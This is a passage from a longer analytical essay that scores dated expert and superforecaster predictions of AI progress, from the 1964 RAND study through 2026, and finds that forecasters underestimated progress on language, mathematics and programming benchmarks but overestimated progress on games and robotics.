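As early as 1964, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked experts for the kind of forecast that was missing from the argument about 2011. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), 82 people answered questionnaires on subjects that included automation. Panel members gave the probability that each breakthrough on a list would happen in successive periods, and the organisers worked out each person's median date. RAND's own informal review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), counts automated translation among the successes, but doesn't compare the year it arrived with the year the experts gave. One error it does measure is that the experts expected the world to reach 8 billion people in 2100, about 80 years too late.

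*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) asked experts in the field when each of many hypothetical AI products would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. The study is especially useful for judging early predictions because it covered many products and recorded the experts' answers before anyone knew the outcomes. If the individual answers survive, someone could check whether the experts who were right about the products also had better judgment about human-level AI.

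## What dated forecasts since 2016 show about expert error

Since 2016, several groups have asked AI experts for dated forecasts with probabilities and later scored them. The argument about 2011 lacked such records. The scored forecasts show that experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve at language, mathematics and programming, but have expected some other advances too soon, including robots that fold laundry.

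### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is the first large record of dated forecasts. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. The survey covered 32 milestones, from winning at poker to proving new theorems, and each was put to a random group of at least 24 respondents. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others gave the probability that it would arrive within a set number of years. The two formats should produce the same forecasts, but people who answered in years tended to expect human-level AI sooner. Nobody knew which format was more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

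In 2023, Scott Alexander's blog post *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the experts' forecasts with what had happened and judged their overall record "just right". Six milestones had come early, six were overdue, and the rest had either arrived about when expected or were not yet due. Only one prediction that the experts had been 90% sure of had failed, which was that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

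That year, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, and the journalist Kelsey Piper argued on their blog, Planned Obsolescence, that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. This seemed to contradict Alexander, but they were mainly talking about forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 about one kind of task. They agreed with him that the 2016 respondents had been reasonably well calibrated. They also saw a pattern in the 2016 answers that a simple count hides, which is that language and programming had advanced faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

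Alexander's own table supports them. The median dates he used put 11 of the 32 milestones in 2023 or earlier, and by his dating AI had reached 11. The experts were right about the total, but only five milestones are on both lists. The six that AI reached early include writing simple programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The six overdue ones include three kinds of video game and folding laundry, but also translation and telephone banking.

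Even the count of early and overdue milestones depends on which answers one uses. Alexander seems to have used only the answers given in years, which give 2023 for the school essay. The averaged answers that Grace and colleagues published give about 2026. By the averaged answers, seven milestones had arrived two or more years early by mid-2023 and only four were overdue, so the experts look somewhat too cautious. Arrival dates are also a matter of judgment. Alexander's first table lists AI as able to transcribe speech as well as a person in 2022 and to film a scene from a new angle in 2021, but his next table lists both as not yet achieved.

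Another problem makes the experts look too optimistic about games. In the later surveys, a milestone counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Those laboratories have little reason to work on *Angry Birds*. But Alexander counted a milestone as reached only once somebody had done it, so a neglected milestone counts as late even if it was feasible. The same problem applies to Watson, because its date depended on IBM's decision to build it.

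By late 2026, AI had reached some of the milestones that the experts had expected to take longest. The years in the third column below are the published medians added to 2016 and rounded.

| Milestone | Median, from answers in years | Median, both kinds of answer | When AI reached it | Error by the second median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 | About right |
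| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2024 | After Alexander's check, by 2026 | At most 2 years too early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2050 | By 2026 | At least 24 years too late |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2059 | Mostly by 2026 | About 33 years too late |
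| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2019 | Not by 2023 | At least 4 years too early |
| Beat the best players of *StarCraft II* | 2020 | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least 1 year too early |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 2021 or 2022 | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least 1 year too early |

The entry for the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, is inferred from results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. The theorem milestone requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and also to think of them itself. By late 2026 AI had proved many results that mathematicians had failed to prove, but people had usually chosen the problems.

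These two errors are much larger than the others, and they change the conclusion. In 2023, one could reasonably say that the 2016 panel's forecasts had been neither too early nor too late. With the mathematics included, its largest errors are all forecasts that were too late. This was probably inevitable to some extent, because a forecast of 2059 can be 33 years too late by 2026 but can't yet be too early. The panel's other distant milestone, a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, had a median forecast of 2049 and could still arrive before or after that year.

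### The same questions six years later

Grace's group repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes that survey of 738 respondents and another of 2,778 in October 2023. The 2022 respondents did far worse than those of 2016. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than their median forecasts and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the range the experts had been 90% sure of.

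Some of the nine milestones had already happened. The poker program Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series champion, in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected this milestone in 2027. Respondents may have thought they had misunderstood the question, because it asked about something AI could already do. But they also expected five milestones to take between four and ten years that ChatGPT reached less than four months after the survey closed. Alexander found a very weak correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which respondents expected milestones and the order in which they arrived.

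His explanation is that many respondents weren't really estimating a date. Somebody who thinks a problem is hard but not hopeless may say "six years" because it sounds about right, and would say the same in any other year. If so, the predicted dates should have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022, whereas they should not have moved if people had kept to their original dates. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. On this account, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because problems that sounded six years away happened to take about six years.

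This resembles the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, calls this moving-horizon bias, but notes that the evidence comes from a limited set of predictions. The surveys fit the pattern only in part. Their date for human-level AI was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. If the expected wait had stayed the same, the 2022 date would have been 2067.

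Those dates are for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the researchers asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the 2023 answer was 2116. Nearly everybody would consider these the same event or close to it, so a gap of 69 years suggests that most respondents had no settled view. Answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 2023, people who answered in years put human-level AI 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. None of these forecasts is due yet, but they differ too much for more than one to be accurate.

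### Contests on benchmarks

Forecasts are easier to check against a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, than against the survey milestones, which someone has to judge. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid for a contest, run through the company Hypermind, to forecast scores on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from professional and university subjects, and MATH has problems from contests for strong high-school students. According to Cotra and Piper, the forecasters expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH, the forecasters expected a best score of 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%.

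Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and thought most of his colleagues would have predicted slower progress still. The paper that introduced MATH had also reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew. A year later, Steinhardt registered new forecasts for July 2023, which were much more accurate. The results fell near the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. His improvement after one bad miss suggests that the 2021 errors came from misjudging the pace of progress, not from anything unpredictable about the tests.

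Cotra and Piper also quote experts who said afterwards that language models had astonished them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Because of hindsight bias, an expert's admission of surprise is more believable than a claim to have expected the result.

A broader contest gave a less one-sided result. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to those with good records. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) calculated each answer's percentile in the combined forecast. The percentiles were spread about evenly, so overall the forecasters did not tend to predict faster or slower progress than occurred.

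The average combines errors in opposite directions. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though by too little to rule out chance. Prieto questions whether all the measures are informative about AI. One was the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. These mostly run scientific simulations, and some lack the kind of chip used for AI. The number of papers in a half-year period may depend mainly on when conference deadlines fall.

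The forecasts weren't very accurate, and they erred in both directions. Prieto scored them on a scale where zero is the result of treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The AI questions averaged 0.7, against 2.2 for all comparable questions on the site, and about 30% of them scored below zero. Forecasts made two years ahead did no worse than those made less than a year ahead. When forecasters were too optimistic, the true value usually fell below the 10th percentile of their forecast. An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions, in 2021, had found weak signs that Metaculus users expected progress to be too fast. So even hobbyists who keep score of their forecasts don't always underestimate AI progress.

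### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their strong records in forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

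| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result was a surprise of 5.4 bits to the superforecasters and 3.5 bits to the experts. The MMLU score was a surprise of 3.8 bits to the superforecasters and 2 bits to the experts. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters, who had the better general forecasting record, underestimated it more.

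The Olympiad figure is the one usually quoted, but it proves little by itself. If calibrated forecasters answer 38 independent questions, the chance that at least one result falls in the most extreme 2.3% on a given side is about 59%. The four AI results together are better evidence. If each percentage is read as the chance of progress at least that fast, the superforecasters gave each of the four results a chance of about 20% or less. If the forecasters were calibrated and the questions unrelated, four such results would occur together about once in 600 times. But the questions were closely related, because better language models raised all four scores. If the results were perfectly correlated, this would happen one time in five. The actual probability must be between these two figures, so the tournament is decent but not overwhelming evidence that people in 2022 expected AI to progress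 more slowly than it did.

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Combining the forecasts helped a lot, but even the combined forecast did not beat the trend rule. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and rare events, which many of the questions concerned. Still, expertise helped less than one might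 have hoped, as it had with Computer Go, where Yamashita's straight line did better than several experts' opinions.

One unresolved forecast helps explain the misses. Cotra and Piper point out that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. Cotra expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025, and the industry almost certainly passed the tournament's figures years ago. Forecasters who expected companies to spend so little would naturally expect test scores to rise slowly. They may have correctly judged what a given amount of computing would achieve but underestimated how much of it companies would buy. Brundage's Atari forecasts and the public's surprise at Google's cars had a similar cause.

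### The forecasts for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the research group AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress over a single year. It recruited them mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, helped to score the survey. Most respondents had some experience in AI but not much, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were not typical experts, and were much closer to the enthusiasts whom Shulman distrusted in 2013 than to the authors whom Grace surveyed.

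| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
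| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for a year in which every score rose a lot. The forecasters were nearly exact on two tests, somewhat too optimistic about fixing software, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it based that on a result of about 66%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. The forecast was therefore more than 12 points too low, making OSWorld a second miss.

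The combined median FrontierMath forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was nearly perfect partly because many people answered after OpenAI announced, midway through the survey, that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (AI Digest, 2025) reports that people who answered before the announcement had a median forecast below 24%, so AI passed their forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its median would have been another large underestimate.

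Some respondents said they forecast low Cybench scores because companies would be reluctant to publish high ones, since a model that does well in security contests might also help criminals. They were wrong about what companies would report rather than about what AI could do. For SWE-Bench, people expected companies to work hard on the test because they liked to advertise their scores on it. Companies did work hard on it, but the score still fell short of the forecast.

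Forecasts of AI's effects were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was some months old. However, Epoch AI calculated that even if revenue had tripled from an up-to-date starting figure, it would have reached only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

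They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the danger that a model could help someone make biological or similar weapons. Epoch AI scored this as having happened, although in April 2025 AI Digest had expected to leave the question unscored because OpenAI had just changed its definition of the category. Scoring the question required a debatable decision a few months later, even though it was carefully written and concerned a published rating.

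People who expected human-level AI before 2030 made more aggressive forecasts than those who expected it later, and were slightly less accurate, though the difference could be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relation between participants' accuracy in its 2022 tournament and their views on the long-term risks. Forecasting benchmarks well for a year is therefore little reason to trust someone's date for human-level AI. The LessWrong reader of 2012 had hoped to judge such dates by checking forecasters' records.

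### The expert panel

The most careful record is now the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy institutes who make new forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Few of the questions have been resolved so far, but two short-term forecasts already seem to have underestimated the pace of progress.

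In November and December 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Just after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than expected. The experts underestimated progress, but the five-year gap exaggerates their error because, as one reader pointed out, the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so about three problems separated the forecasts for 2026 and 2030.

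The second case concerns how long a software task AI can complete. METR, an independent evaluator, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the panel began answering on 20 April 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress that the experts expected in eight months had arrived in less than three weeks.

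The panel also raised its forecast of AI's overall impact. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the same people rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One upward revision isn't evidence of error, since people should change their minds when they learn something. But a calibrated forecaster can't expect to keep revising in the same direction, because if she did, she should make the whole change now. If the panel keeps revising upwards until it ends, its first forecasts were probably too low.

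The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence is now 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. Both dates are conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that it exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. To count, a system would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and errors in the short-term forecasts are only weak evidence about their accuracy.

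### Forecasts for 2026 and the run of solved problems

In January 2026 Cotra published ten forecasts for the year. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by December and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts on 13 August, with considerable help from AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
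|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Finish a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player who has practised *Slay the Spire 2* for 50 hours: not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of ten minutes or more that could pass at a festival: not done |
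| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as a named classic: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply that about five of the ten tasks should happen by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they were spread evenly. Four had happened by then, on a generous count. That is consistent with her conclusion, but with ten related tasks, perfectly accurate forecasts could easily have produced the same result. Several people whose views she respects had told her in January that she was too bullish, but she turned out not to be.

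Cotra's forecast about the mathematics paper was hard to judge. Over the summer, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that computers checked. But when she announced that her forecast had been beaten, several readers objected that AI still could not explain its results well enough to write the paper. Cotra counted the forecast as beaten "in spirit" because she had been thinking of the mathematics when she made it. If it counts, it surprised her by 2.3 bits.

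After the summer's results, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI in November 2026. Most mathematicians would have ranked that problem above all others. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and only one of the others had an accepted solution before 2026. Several groups had recorded forecasts about this kind of event.

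LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems. The medians were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts pointed to the gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad and to a statement in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts answered that an Olympiad problem yields to known techniques and takes a gifted student an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Some thought, wrongly, that the current kind of AI could never have the necessary new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala had relied on the same objection when they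 used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of insight.

The November 2026 proof doesn't count toward a forecast of 10% by 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question treats a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. The proof therefore can't count before late 2028. Because of this rule, Mayland gave just 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Experts who gave high figures for 2027 will lose points, although they were right about the mathematics.

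One can still estimate the surprise, and it is not astonishing under either of two readings of the question. If the Clay Institute acted as soon as its rules allow, the event would fall around the end of 2028. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2027 and 2030 gives about a 13% chance by then, or roughly three bits of surprise. Someone who overlooked the question's exact terms and gave the proof itself a 10% chance would have been surprised by slightly more than 3.3 bits.

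Metaculus users were closer on one question and further off on another. In late 2025, on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), they gave a 38% chance that the next problem solved would be solved by AI. An AI solution would be a surprise of only 1.4 bits, but that question doesn't cover timing. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) does, and in mid-2026 its median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people had answered, and they were forecasting an AI that works independently and has its proof published in a journal, which is harder than finding a proof with human help.

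So forecasters had given AI a modest but real chance of solving one famous problem, and Hassabis, whom many had dismissed as a businessman promoting his company, was roughly right about the timing. None of these questions covered how many open problems AI would settle in a year. A forecaster could have given 20% to a single spectacular proof without foreseeing the dozens of lesser ones. The theorem milestone in the surveys comes closest to a forecast of the whole run, since it requires AI to prove publishable results routinely. Experts in 2016 put that around 2060. By 2022 the median answer given in years was 2037, which was still more than ten years too late.

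### Where the errors fall

These records come from different people and different years, but some of the errors repeat.

| Subject | Usual error | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of language, mathematics and programming | Too slow | The contests of 2019 and 2021, the 2022 survey and tournament, and LEAP. The survey for 2025 was closer |
| Video games and household robots | Too fast | The 2016 survey |
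| Computing hardware and numbers of papers | Too fast | The Metaculus tournament |
| Revenue of AI companies | Too slow | The survey for 2025 |
| Public concern about AI | Too fast | The survey for 2025 |

Experts misjudged which kinds of work would be harder for AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. By August 2026, AI was solving long-standing mathematical problems, but Cotra still thought its writing was poor. A machine can check a proof, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. No program can determine whether a novel will sell or whether a shirt is folded well enough for a shop.

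That difference affects which forecasts get made, because tournament questions need outcomes that can be checked, and AI has improved fastest at tasks with checkable outcomes. Cotra makes the same point about her own list, whose tasks she chose partly because they were easy to specify. A collection of tournament questions will therefore contain too many benchmarks and too few tasks like planning a wedding. The finding that experts underestimate the speed of progress on benchmarks is solid, but it doesn't follow that they underestimate the speed of AI progress as a whole.

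The economic evidence is thinner and mixed. Revenue grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected, while the Metaculus forecasts for technology companies' market values were slightly too high. Many of the most useful questions are still open. LEAP's median expert expects driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland forecast 2.2%, because he expects regulation and the work of entering each city to hold the technology back. If he is right, experts will have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve but overestimated how fast people would adopt it, which is roughly the mistake Thrun and the car makers made after 2010.

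### How far this bears on 2011

The dated forecasts go back only to 2016, and the oldest are the most balanced. The 2016 respondents correctly predicted how many milestones would be reached by 2023, and Metaculus users in 2021 were, if anything, too optimistic. The consistent underestimates begin with forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, when companies were starting to spend enormous sums on language models. Neither those models nor that spending existed when IBM and Google began their projects, so the recent misses don't show that experts always underestimate AI, or that they did around 2011.

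The 2016 survey still helps explain the earlier dispute, because it shows how the choice of examples can change the conclusion. The panel's overall forecast was about right. But in 2023, a writer who picked programming and open-ended questions would have concluded that AI had advanced faster than the experts predicted, while one who picked *Angry Birds* and laundry would have concluded that it had advanced more slowly. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had two examples and no panel of experts, so they couldn't have known whether their examples were representative.

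The difference between language and robotics is less useful for judging the milestones around 2011. Later experts tended to predict language milestones too late and robotics milestones too early. But Watson, a language system, arrived when its builders said it could, and Google's self-driving car was demonstrated earlier than expected, though it became a business later than expected.
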